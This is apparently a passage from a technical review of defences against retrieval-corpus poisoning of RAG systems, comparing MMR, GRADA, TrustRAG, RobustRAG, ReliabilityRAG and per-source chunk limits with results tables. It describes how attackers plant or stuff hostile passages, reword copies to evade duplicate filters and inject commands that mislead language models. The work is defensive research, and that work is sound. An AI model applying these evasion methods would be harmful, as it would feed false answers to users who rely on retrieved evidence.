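Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) appear to have run the only published test of MMR against poisoning, in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They used two public collections, SciFact (5,183 documents and 300 questions about scientific claims) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents and 323 questions about nutrition and medicine). For each question they added five hostile documents containing the full question. A retriever that combined keyword and semantic search supplied 50 candidates, and MMR with λ = 0.7 selected ten.

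They measured exposure, the share of questions with at least one of the hostile documents in the top ten. They also measured nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top.

| | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure without MMR | 100% | 91.0% |
| Exposure with MMR | 100% | 91.0% |
| nDCG before the attack | .465 | .267 |
| nDCG under attack, without MMR | .183 | .160 |
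| nDCG under attack, with MMR | .234 | .164 |

MMR did not reduce exposure. On SciFact, it recovered about a fifth of the ranking quality lost to the attack, and on NFCorpus it recovered very little.

The exposure result is weak evidence about stuffing, however, because MMR always takes the most relevant candidate first. If a hostile document ranks first, exposure can't fall no matter how many other hostile documents MMR removes. A limit of one chunk per source would fail this test for the same reason. Stuffing depends on how many slots the attacker holds. Before re-ranking, hostile documents took an average of 5.0 of the ten slots on SciFact and 4.2 on NFCorpus, but Sung and colleagues don't report the number after MMR. The rise in nDCG on SciFact suggests that some hostile documents moved down or dropped out.

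The test also used only one value of λ, and at that value even near-copies keep three slots in the worked example. A lower value might have had a larger effect. Sung and colleagues tested only retrieval, so their results don't show whether MMR changed any answers.

### Methods that favour agreement

Some defences do the opposite and promote chunks that resemble the others. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that attackers write text to match the question rather than the honest documents. In the paper's data, honest documents had an average similarity of .82 to each other, while hostile documents averaged only .35 to honest ones.

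GRADA, their re-ranker, works in four steps:

1. Retrieve at least twice as many documents as the prompt needs, usually ten for five slots.
2. Link every pair of documents, with a weight equal to their similarity.
3. Give every document the same starting score, then repeatedly pass scores along the links in proportion to their weights, as Google's PageRank algorithm does with web pages.
4. Keep the documents with the highest final scores.

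A document scores well if it resembles many others, especially others that score well themselves. One version of GRADA also subtracts a penalty from each link for how closely the two documents match the question:

weight = max(sim(i, j) − α × (sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)), 0)

With α = 0.4, the value Zheng and colleagues chose, two documents may lose their link entirely if each is more similar to the question than to the other document.

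They tested GRADA with one hostile document per question. The table gives the attack success rate of *PoisonedRAG* against GPT-3.5-Turbo on three question sets.

| Re-ranking | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 46.5% | 59.0% |
| GRADA with embeddings | 26.1% | 29.0% | 48.6% |
| GRADA with shared words | 13.5% | 16.5% | 45.0% |
| GRADA with shared words and the penalty | 3.0% | 8.5% | 10.0% |

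These large reductions come from tests with a single hostile document, which is not stuffing. Zheng and colleagues used one because the original attack's five documents filled every slot and always succeeded. They argue that clustering could merge such documents into one beforehand. When they added more hostile documents, the version with embeddings became almost as vulnerable as a system with no defence. The version with the penalty still reduced attack success by 27% when half of the ten retrieved documents were hostile. Their stated assumption in GRADA is that hostile documents are a minority.

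The penalty may also work partly because of how the attack builds its text. *PoisonedRAG* starts every hostile passage with the question, so those passages match it unusually well. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that at least 8 of 21 published evaluations of defences used hostile text containing the question. When they deleted the question from the *PoisonedRAG* passages, the retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. They did not test GRADA. GRADA's researchers found that deleting the question from a passage already in the prompt slightly increased attack success, from 54.3% to 59.3% on average, so an attacker doesn't need the question there to persuade the model.

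### Novelty against consensus

GRADA's simplest version reverses MMR's result on the worked example. Each chunk's score depends mainly on its total similarity to the other five. That total is 2 × .90 + 3 × .55 = 3.45 for an honest chunk, 2 × .98 + 3 × .55 = 3.61 for a hostile near-copy, and 2 × .60 + 3 × .55 = 2.85 for a reworded hostile chunk. The near-copies therefore rank above every honest chunk, and the reworded hostile chunks rank below. The full calculation gives the same order.

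The next table shows how many of the four slots the attacker gets under each method. The counts for the source limits hold if the hostile chunks share a label and each honest chunk has its own.

| Method | Near-copies | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 3 | 3 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| DPP | 1 | 3 |
| GRADA without the penalty | 3 | 1 |
| Limit of two chunks per source | 2 | 2 |
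| Limit of one chunk per source | 1 | 1 |

Only the source limits keep the attacker below three slots in both columns, because they depend on the labels and not on the wording.

Novelty and consensus conflict even more clearly when only one chunk is hostile. Suppose chunk X contains a false claim, has a relevance of .60, and has a similarity of .55 to each of B, C and D. MMR with λ = 0.5 selects B first. C's value is then −.025, as before, while X's is 0.5 × .60 − 0.5 × .55 = .025, so MMR selects X second although C is far more relevant. X would beat C with any relevance above .50. GRADA would rank X last, because its total similarity is 1.65 and each honest chunk's is 2.35.

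Consensus methods fail when the attacker supplies more text than the honest sources do. Suppose a hostile chunks compete with b honest ones. Chunks on the same side resemble each other at t, and chunks on opposite sides at x. The total for a hostile chunk minus the total for an honest one is

[(a − 1)t + bx] − [(b − 1)t + ax] = (a − b)(t − x)

Chunks on the same side are more similar to each other (t) than to chunks on the other side (x), so if both sides agree equally closely, the side with more chunks scores higher. With GRADA's averages of .82 for t and .35 for x, four hostile chunks would each have a total similarity of 3.51, while three honest chunks would each have 3.04. Retrieving more candidates helps only if enough of the additional ones are honest.

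Other defences treat close agreement as a warning sign. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, found that hostile documents were closer to each other than to honest documents in 896 of 900 cases. Their defence removes the most suspicious cluster, and treats a cluster as more suspicious if it is large, tight and a good match for the question. GRADA would promote the same cluster if it were large enough. In the example with reworded chunks, the honest group is tighter, so a rule based on tightness would flag it instead of the hostile group.

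### When each assumption holds

Selecting passages for novelty works well when the repetition comes from one origin, such as overlapping chunks of a long manual, and the question has several parts, such as a request for an overview of a subject. It is also less likely to promote a lone false claim if only trusted staff can edit the collection. It works poorly when the question depends on one disputed fact, because honest sources should then say much the same thing.

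Consensus works in the opposite conditions, when several honest documents address the same point and outnumber the hostile ones. Questions about well-covered facts often meet both conditions. Questions about obscure subjects may not, because an attacker can outnumber one or two honest pages with a handful of texts. Consensus also works less well when the answer combines different facts, because the honest documents have less in common. This probably explains why GRADA's versions without the penalty had so little effect on HotpotQA.

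Recent changes are another hard case. If a company replaced its chief executive yesterday, the first correct report disagrees with hundreds of older pages. MMR would tend to keep it and GRADA would tend to drop it. Neither method can distinguish a true new report from a false one, because both only compare texts.

Copying undermines consensus even without an attacker. Twelve newspapers that print one agency story look like strong agreement, but there is only one original report. A system could reduce this error by keeping one chunk per source before it measures agreement, counting the original report as the source where possible. In the worked example, this would leave H1, B, C and D. H1 would have a total similarity of 1.65 and the others 2.35 each, so the hostile chunk would rank last however the attacker had worded the two hostile chunks that were removed. Nobody appears to have tested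 this combination, and it would fail if the system mistook the attacker's texts for independent sources.

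## What tests show about stuffing attacks

No published test has turned up that runs the same stuffing attack on one RAG system with and without a source limit, so the evidence for a limit comes from experiments that changed something similar. In the closest one, a language model read only one report from each group of copies, but it was judging a stream of news claims, not answering questions from the top K retrieved chunks. Other researchers varied the number of planted chunks or removed chunks that resembled each other.

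### One report per group of copies

Metales and colleagues simulated 30 days of news about 671 claims, of which 171 were false. A small language model learned from the news only the claims that another model, acting as a judge, had accepted. Each false claim started with one report, followed by ten word-for-word copies. Each true claim had one to three independent original reports, some with copies of their own.

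In one version of the simulation, the judge read every report of a claim that had arrived so far, up to ten. In the other, a detector grouped the copies and the judge read only the earliest report in each group. This amounts to a source limit with c = 1, where "source" means the original report.

| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports | Copied lies accepted, one per group | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per group |
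|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Acceptance of copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points. Removing the copies affected Gemini 2.5 Flash least because it tends to accept a claim that appears in only one report.

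Many copied lies still got through, partly because the detector missed some copies, which then reached the judge as separate sources. The researchers chose at random which copies the detector caught, using the detection rate they had measured on lightly edited copies.

The experiment tests repetition but not crowding out. The reports did not compete for slots and none of them contradicted the lie, so removing a copy never brought in opposing evidence. A source limit in a RAG system often would, so it could be more effective than it was here. But the judge ruled again whenever the evidence it was shown changed, so it had more chances to accept a lie with eleven reports when it could read them all. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer rounds of judging, whereas a RAG system usually answers a question once.

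The method had no effect in two cases. When the attacker reworded every copy, the detector (which compares wording) linked none of them, and the judges accepted the same share of lies as before: 64% for Llama 3.2, 67% for phi4 and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method also made no difference when two sources colluded, because there were no copies to remove. A source limit that relied on this detector's labels would fail in the same cases.

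### The same test on real articles

Metales and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,084 real news articles. They inserted a sentence stating the claim into each article and ran the detectors on the edited articles, instead of drawing hits and misses at random. This time they combined the wording detector with their test for new names and numbers.

| Attack | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
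|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

Each percentage is the share of lies a judge accepted. The gains on reworded lies came entirely from the test for names and numbers. With the wording detector alone, phi4 still accepted 67% of the reworded lies.

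The reductions were larger than in the simulation because a copy could match any report already in its group, not just the original. The detector's misses were also concentrated in a few groups of rewrites, so fewer lies appeared to the judge to come from two or more sources.

The result for plain copies is partly circular because the researchers used the same wording detector to find those articles. The rewrites don't have this problem, but they came from only 20 groups, which the researchers reused for all 171 lies. The judge also read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence. The experiment therefore tests detection on real articles, but not how a model responds to reading them.

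With the protection, acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones, so it now accepted fewer of both. Operators of models that behave like this would also see more true claims rejected.

Metales and colleagues also tried removing the judge and accepting any claim reported by two groups. This rule accepted 99% of the colluding lies but only half of the true claims. Grouping copies correctly makes the evidence fairer, but the system still needs a way to weigh it.

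### One planted chunk instead of five

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a setup closer to RAG. For each question, they planted either one or five passages from *PoisonedRAG* in a system that retrieves five, then counted how many of 100 answers contained the attacker's answer.

| Model | Question set | None planted | One planted | Five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
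| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 8 | 57 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 19 | 80 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 5 | 72 | 98 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a source limit would do. If all five planted passages had come from one source, a limit of one passage per source would have kept only the highest-scoring one. Ordinary passages would have filled the other four slots, provided the search had fetched enough candidates. The model would then have read almost the same context as in the test with one planted passage. On that reasoning, the limit would have cut the attacker's answers from 96 to about 60 for Llama-3-8B. This is an inference, because Dahal and Xiong did not test a source limit, and the surviving passage might be more or less persuasive than the one they planted.

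By this estimate, a limit of one would remove less than half of the attack's effect. The count of 60 overstates the remaining harm, however, because it includes answers that mention the attacker's claim only to reject it. A language model that graded the same 100 answers labeled 35 as endorsing the claim and marked its verdict on nine as uncertain.

Dahal and Xiong also reran the successful attacks with one planted passage at a time, leaving the other planted passages' slots empty. In all 96 cases with five planted passages, at least one of the five was enough by itself to make Llama-3-8B give the attacker's answer, so the attack didn't depend on several passages making the same claim. The extra passages probably helped mostly by keeping ordinary text out of the prompt, although testing the five separately also gave the attacker five chances to succeed.

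A source limit might also make other defences work better. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that block the answer when the retrieval scores show an unusual gap or spread. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none of the 96 with five. Five high-scoring passages together don't produce the unusual gap or spread that one produces among four ordinary passages. The detectors might catch these attacks if a source limit first reduced the five planted passages to one, but nobody has tested this combination.

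### Duplicate filters

A filter that removes duplicates can work like a source limit when an attacker repeats one text. *PoisonedRAG* included a filter that compares hashes of the texts, but it removes only exact copies, so an attacker can evade it by changing one character in each copy.

Kumar and Sahaym tested a broader version that also removes chunks with nearly identical embeddings. It missed 68% of the passages from *PoisonedRAG*, which make the same false claim in different words because a language model wrote each one separately. After the researchers deleted the question that opens every passage, it missed 99%. On medical, financial and legal collections, it missed between 34% and 79% of passages that followed the same pattern.

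### Retrieving more chunks

Raising K, the number of chunks retrieved, makes room for more ordinary text without removing anything. This weakened the attack in *PoisonedRAG*, but later tests found less benefit. Jiao and colleagues tested raising K and removing a suspicious cluster of similar chunks, separately and together, against an attacker who planted three passages per question.

| Method | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
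|---|---|---|
| K = 5 | 76% | 22% |
| K = 10 | 74% | 26% |
| K = 5, suspicious cluster removed | 8% | 60% |
| K = 10, near-duplicates and suspicious cluster removed | 3% | 86% |

Doubling K from five to ten chunks barely changed accuracy on its own. But once the filter had removed most of the planted text, the extra chunks raised accuracy from 60% to 86%, presumably because they supplied evidence missing from the first five. This supports fetching more candidates than the prompt needs and then applying a source limit, although the filter in this experiment used similarity rather than source labels.

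Extra chunks can help only if some contain the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, worked about equally well at every K they tried. For most of these questions, the system normally retrieved only one correct text in its top five, so a larger K added mostly irrelevant material.

A medium-sized addition of correct texts to the collection cut the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* from 62% to 11%, and a large one cut it to 3%. The planted texts also took fewer slots, because correct texts outranked many of them.

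A source limit can free four slots, but on the original Natural Questions collection it would often fill them with text that doesn't answer the question. The limit should help more on subjects that many sources cover, such as a major news event, than on subjects where only one genuine page has the answer.

### TrustRAG and RAGDefender

TrustRAG and RAGDefender are published defences that remove groups of similar chunks after retrieval. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved chunks into clusters and discards those that are suspiciously alike. It then prompts the model to resolve conflicts between the remaining chunks and what it learned in training. RAGDefender uses clusters and shared terms to estimate how many chunks are malicious, then removes that many, choosing the most similar ones.

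In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG cut the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions from 62% to 5% and raised accuracy from 27% to 68%. It reduced the success rates of all seven targeted attacks they tried to 6% or less.

The same benchmark gives some idea of how much a defence can reduce accuracy. In its test of another attack, Phantom, on Natural Questions, the system retrieved none of the planted texts. It answered 99% of questions correctly without a defence and 82% with TrustRAG. Since no hostile text reached the prompt in either case, the 17-point loss must come from TrustRAG itself.

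Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG with Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA. With five planted passages, it cut the number of answers containing the attacker's claim from 96 to 32. With one planted passage, the number stayed at 60 because TrustRAG removed the claim from 20 answers but introduced it into 20 others.

That second result overstates the number of new failures. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only six of the 20 new failures. In the other 14, the model mentioned the attacker's claim but questioned or rejected the evidence for it. The language model grader also found that TrustRAG reduced endorsements of the claim from 35 to 11.

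Different scoring methods also explain much of the gap between the 5% in one paper and the 32 answers in the other. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. When Dahal and Xiong used a language model to grade attacks with five planted passages, they found endorsement rates of about 3% on Natural Questions and 10% on HotpotQA, excluding answers the grader could not classify.

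TrustRAG's clustering looks for groups of similar passages, so it can't detect a single planted one. The fall from 35 endorsements to 11 probably comes from the conflict-resolution step, in which the model draws on its own knowledge. That step should work better for questions about encyclopaedia facts than for questions about a company's private documents.

Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code for both defences on the passages from *PoisonedRAG*. They tested it on ten chunks (five honest and five planted) and on the five highest-scoring of those ten, nearly all of which were planted.

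| Defence | Chunks examined | Planted chunks removed | Honest chunks removed | Planted chunks left per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 10 | 99.6% | 12.2% | 0.02 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 99.0% | 9.5% | 0.05 |
| RAGDefender | 10 | 88.4% | 5.2% | 0.58 |
| RAGDefender | 5 | 71.4% | 23.8% | 1.37 |

TrustRAG removed more of the planted text than a source limit of one would, since the limit would leave one planted chunk per question. But when TrustRAG examined only five chunks, it left the model with no retrieved text for 84 of the 100 questions. The attack fails in those cases because the model has to answer from memory or decline. A source limit applied to a larger pool would keep one planted chunk and add four from other sources, so the model would have other evidence but would still receive the false claim.

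Attackers can weaken such defences by varying their text. Attacks against the filter that Jiao and colleagues built succeeded 6% of the time in its standard test, but 23% of the time when the attacker selected passages that were less alike.

Honest sources can also resemble one another. When Jiao and colleagues gave their filter correct passages that paraphrased each other, with no attack, it removed about 36% of the honest chunks. Accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 90% on ordinary retrieved text. The filter could similarly remove reports from three newspapers that had independently confirmed an election result. A source limit with correct labels would keep at least one chunk from each newspaper if those chunks ranked high enough.

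### Tests that use source labels

Few published tests give a defence any information about where a text came from. One exception is *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which tests a system that answers questions about building rules and keeps a list of approved documents. The researchers planted 360 documents that were not on the list. Without the defence, the system retrieved 96.9% of the planted text it could have retrieved, but it retrieved none when the list was enforced.

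In one defended run, the candidate pool still held about 55 planted chunks per attacked question, but none reached the model because the approved list removed them by source, regardless of their content. This is good evidence that a program can reliably enforce a source rule when the labels are correct. But the approved list excludes unknown sources completely, and a source limit would still admit up to c chunks from each of them. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an attacker edits an approved document.

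The full system stopped every attack, but only partly because of the list. A separate check withheld any answer it couldn't confirm from the evidence. It withheld answers to 76% of all questions and 73% of those that nobody had attacked. The attack success rate alone doesn't show how often this happened.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ranked chunks partly by how reliable their type of source was supposed to be. The test used 120 documents and ten questions, and the researchers had assigned every hostile document to an unreliable source type beforehand. They acknowledge that this built some success into the design. A real attacker would choose a source that looked reliable. Even with this advantage, the method did worse than ordinary ranking on two of the ten questions.

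### Why benchmark results can mislead

Most of these tests reuse the passages from *PoisonedRAG* or imitate them. The five passages for each question are short and make the same claim, which is the kind of similarity a filter for similar chunks is designed to detect. Kumar and Sahaym argue that this similarity comes from how the attack's creators built it, so a high removal rate may be weak evidence of how well a filter works against attackers who write differently.

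Simple checks could also identify the planted text in these tests without interpreting its meaning. In one collection, the median planted passage had 36 words and the median honest one had 81. On the medical collection, a check that used only word count caught every planted passage and flagged no honest ones. On the general collection, a check for the user's question inside the passage also caught every planted passage, but flagged 2.5% of the honest text. A sophisticated defence that scores just as well may be relying on the same clues.

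Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the clues mattered by adding meaningless text to the medical passages while keeping the false claim. TrustRAG's filter missed 83% of the longer passages, up from none of the originals. RAGDefender missed only 15% of the longer passages, but the share of honest chunks it removed rose from about 6% to 36%.

Of the 21 published evaluations surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate (the share of honest text a defence removes) for the settings they used. Without that rate, a defence that discards nearly everything can look excellent.

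A source limit ignores length and wording, so it avoids these shortcuts. But the source labels in a benchmark for such limits could easily create a worse one. Three of the four attacks that Kumar and Sahaym reproduced don't specify sources for the planted texts, so the researchers had to invent them. In their data, the invented labels perfectly separated hostile from honest text, so the researchers don't treat any result that used those labels as evidence of detection.

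Whether the planted texts all share one source label or each have their own could decide in advance how a source limit performs in a test. Both setups are realistic for some attackers, so the results of a benchmark that reports only one depend more on its assumptions than on the defence.

### The missing experiment

A convincing test would use a collection with real source labels, such as web pages with their domains. The collection should include long documents and websites with many pages, because these are the legitimate sources a limit is most likely to affect. The questions should cover some subjects with many correct sources and some with only one or two. Some questions should be about recent or private facts, so that the model can't answer them from memory.

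The planted texts should match the legitimate ones in length, vary in wording and leave out the user's question. The experimenter would assign them all to one source, then split them between two, then give each its own. Some should come from websites that also have legitimate pages, so that the source label alone doesn't reveal which texts are planted. There should also be more planted texts than context slots. Otherwise, any rule that discards chunks and fetches replacements will look effective, because the planted texts will soon run out.

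Researchers could compare several selection rules with only modest changes to an existing experiment. Pathak and Sharma assume that their system doesn't check the identity of sources, and their ten planted documents filled all ten slots. Researchers could add source labels to the collection, plant more documents and run the attack again under each rule.

| Selection rule | What it would measure |
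|---|---|
| Plain top K | How well the attack works without a defence |
| c = 1, 2 and 3, with freed slots refilled | The full effect of a source limit |
| c = 2, with freed slots left empty | The effect of less repetition without extra rival evidence |
| c = 2, with some labels wrong | How much false splits and false merges weaken the limit |
| TrustRAG or a similar filter | Whether comparing text works as well as comparing labels |

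All these systems should search the same pool of candidates and use the same K. If only the system with a limit searched more deeply, nobody could tell whether the limit or the deeper search had helped.

Dahal and Xiong provide a good way to score the results. They answer every question four times, with and without planted text and with and without the defence, and calculate

net reduction = share of attacker answers prevented − share newly introduced

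TrustRAG's net reduction on HotpotQA was 0.64 (0.65 − 0.01) with five planted passages and 0 (0.20 − 0.20) with one. The two answers without planted text show what the defence does when there is no attack. A grader should check whether each answer endorses the attacker's claim, not just whether it contains the words. The grader should also count correct answers and refusals separately, because models with similar attack success rates can refuse at different rates. Lee and Kim found two models with attack success rates of about 21%, but one refused 36% of the questions and the other refused 20%.

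The test would also need more than the usual 100 questions. If d is the share of questions on which the defence changes the outcome in either direction, and the net reduction is small, the 95% margin of error for n questions is roughly

1.96 × √(d / n)

TrustRAG changed 40 outcomes out of 100, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, close to the interval Dahal and Xiong report. With 1,000 questions, the margin would fall to about 4 points. That should be enough to distinguish a useful source limit from one that does nothing, but comparing c = 1 with c = 2 might need several thousand questions.

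## What a source limit guarantees, and attackers with many sources

An experiment only shows how a source limit performs against the attacks it tests. But one property of a fixed limit holds for every attack, because it follows from how the program counts chunks.

### The slot bound

Suppose an attacker controls s sources. The program accepts at most c chunks from each, so at most c × s hostile chunks can get in, and there are only K slots to fill:

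hostile slots ≤ min(K, c × s)

With K = 10 and c = 2, one hostile source can hold at most two slots, and three can hold at most six. This bound doesn't depend on how many chunks the attacker writes, how they are worded or how well they match the question. Without a limit, one source could take all ten slots, as the planted texts did in Pathak and Sharma's experiment.

| Hostile sources (K = 10) | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
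|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The bound can break or be weaker than it looks. If one source is mistakenly split into several, it gets several allowances, and refilling leftover slots lets in chunks that are over the limit. An attacker who plants text on someone else's site makes that site a hostile source, which can push the site's honest chunks out of the context.

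The bound also limits how many slots a source can fill, not its share of the text. If only one chunk from an honest source matches the question and the spare slots stay empty, a hostile source with two chunks fills two-thirds of the context.

### Few slots can still mean a lot of influence

When a model reads all K chunks together, nothing limits how much one chunk can change the answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how one hostile chunk among ten affects a system with no defence. Under a limit of one chunk per source, a single hostile source could still produce much the same context.

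| Model | Question set | Attack success, false claim | Attack success, injected command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA (recent news) | 80% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 37% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B | RealtimeQA | 76% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 38% | 93% |

Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 69% to 16% when the chunk made a false claim and to 5% when it contained a command. These are small models from 2023, and newer ones may resist better. The slot bound held in every row of the table, but the models still gave the attacker's chosen answer to between 37% and 97% of the questions.

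A guarantee about answers therefore needs a second limit, on how much each chunk can affect the result. Two published defences provide this limit by having the model answer from each chunk separately.

### RobustRAG

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, runs the same question through the model once per chunk and then combines the answers. A hostile chunk can corrupt the answer drawn from it but not the other answers.

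The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where the system simply takes a vote. Suppose h hostile chunks enter the top K and push out the h lowest-ranked honest ones. That leaves K − h honest votes. The worst the attacker can do is give all h hostile votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe whenever

winner's honest votes − runner-up's honest votes > h

With K = 10 and h = 2, eight honest votes remain. If they split 6 to 2, the lead is four and the attacker can't overturn it. If they split 5 to 3, the attacker can force a tie.

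Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers, which is two of ten at the default settings. The model then answers the question again from these keywords, without seeing any chunk. A single hostile chunk can't add a keyword that no other answer contains, but it can bring a keyword found in one honest answer up to the threshold.

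To certify a question, a separate program finds which keywords the attacker could either push over the threshold or leave below it. If there are more than 15 such keywords, the program stops without certifying the question. Otherwise, it generates the final answer for every combination and certifies the question only if all the answers are correct. Xiang and colleagues also built a version for longer texts, which adds up the model's probabilities for the next word across the separate chunks.

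With one hostile chunk in ten, they certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% of the RealtimeQA questions with written answers, and 26% to 36% of Natural Questions. A figure of 38% means that for 38 questions in 100, no text in that one slot could make the answer wrong. The keyword version did much better against the attacks they ran. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, it answered 72% of questions correctly under either attack, and each attack succeeded 15% of the time. The worst possible attack would presumably leave accuracy between 38% and 72%.

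When there was no attack, the defence was about as accurate as plain RAG on short questions (71% for this version, compared with 69%), though it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The guarantee weakens as hostile chunks are added and disappears when they fill five of the ten slots. The method suits questions that a single chunk can answer. When the answer combines facts from several chunks, the model may answer only "I don't know" from each chunk alone, and Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

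### ReliabilityRAG

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also start from separate answers, but use them to choose documents instead of counting votes:

1. Ask the model the question once per retrieved document, and drop documents that yield "I don't know".
2. Have a second model, trained to detect contradictions, compare every pair of answers.
3. Find the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, take the one with the higher-ranked documents.
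4. Give the model that set and ask for a final answer.

If documents {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are both consistent sets of the largest size, the program chooses {1, 2, 3}. The model then reads the chosen documents together, so it can still combine facts from several of them.

If the contradiction detector never made a mistake, honest answers never contradicted each other, and every hostile answer contradicted every honest one, then any consistent set would be either all honest or all hostile. The honest documents would therefore be chosen whenever they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for a detector that makes errors: if at most a fifth of the documents are hostile and the error rates are low enough, the chance that a hostile document gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as K grows.

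"Low enough" is a demanding condition. If there are m honest documents, the detector's chance of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 1 in 2m, which is about 6% for eight documents and 3% for sixteen. The detector used in the paper gets about 9% of pairs wrong on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests have three categories, so their error rates aren't directly comparable with the theorem's limit, and they don't establish that the detector meets it. The theorem also applies only when K is "large enough", so the measured results matter more for a system with ten slots.

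The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained an injected command. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers. The biography figures are scores out of 100 from a language model acting as judge.

| Method | RealtimeQA, no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies, no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
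| Plain RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Both defences protected short answers well. RobustRAG lost about 20 points on biographies even without an attack, because a few keywords can't include enough detail about a person's life, while ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing.

Shen and colleagues favour high-ranked documents because search engines have spent two decades making high ranks hard to fake. That assumption is fair for web search but poor for a collection searched by embeddings, where Pathak and Sharma's planted documents easily outscored the ordinary ones.

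The same assumption helps explain their most striking result, that accuracy on Natural Questions held up reasonably well with up to 40% of the documents hostile. For larger searches, their program repeatedly draws two documents at random from 50, favouring high ranks, and compares the answers from these samples. The hostile documents were all at the bottom of the ranking, and at the weights used in their main tests, the last 20 of 50 documents receive under 4% of the draws. If an attacker held the top ten places instead, 65% of the draws would be hostile documents, and about 88% of the samples would contain hostile text.

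### From few hostile chunks to few hostile sources

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both assume that few of the retrieved chunks are hostile. A single source can break this assumption by stuffing. Xiang and colleagues recommend adding a retrieval step that reduces the number of hostile chunks before their defence begins.

A source limit is one such step. If it allows c chunks per source and an attacker controls s sources, at most c × s chunks are hostile, so an operator can make an assumption about the number of hostile sources instead of hostile chunks. ReliabilityRAG's theorem allows a fifth of the documents to be hostile, or two in ten, which covers one hostile source with c = 2 or two with c = 1. RobustRAG's guarantee fails at five hostile chunks in ten, so with c = 2 it can hold against two hostile sources but not three. An operator can more plausibly argue that an attacker controls only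 one or two sources than that the attacker will write only one or two chunks.

The limit supplies only half of what a vote needs, however. The honest chunks must also win. If g honest chunks give the right answer on their own and w give the same wrong answer that the attacker wants, a simple vote is safe when

g > w + c × s

With K = 10, c = 2 and two hostile sources, the attacker can have four votes and the honest sources six. If two of the honest chunks don't contain the answer, the vote is tied four to four. For many questions in the Natural Questions dataset, ordinary search found only one correct text in its top five, so no way of counting votes could protect those answers.

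The limit can even hurt when hostile sources outnumber honest ones. If each source gets at most two votes and the only honest source is an official manual, the manual's five relevant chunks get two votes, while two hostile websites get four between them.

Counting each chunk as a vote also gives a source with two chunks twice as many votes as a source with one. RobustRAG can answer from small groups of chunks that are adjacent in the ranking, instead of from single chunks. Grouping by source would give each source one vote, so s hostile sources would have at most s votes whatever the value of c. The proof would need some adjustment, because hostile chunks could still push part of an honest group out of the context. No published test of a source limit combined with either defence was found.

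### One persuasive chunk

A source limit can't keep out attacks that need only one slot, such as *DenialRAG* and *ToxicRAG*. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also needs only one slot. Both of its versions changed answers on several question sets and did better than earlier attacks.

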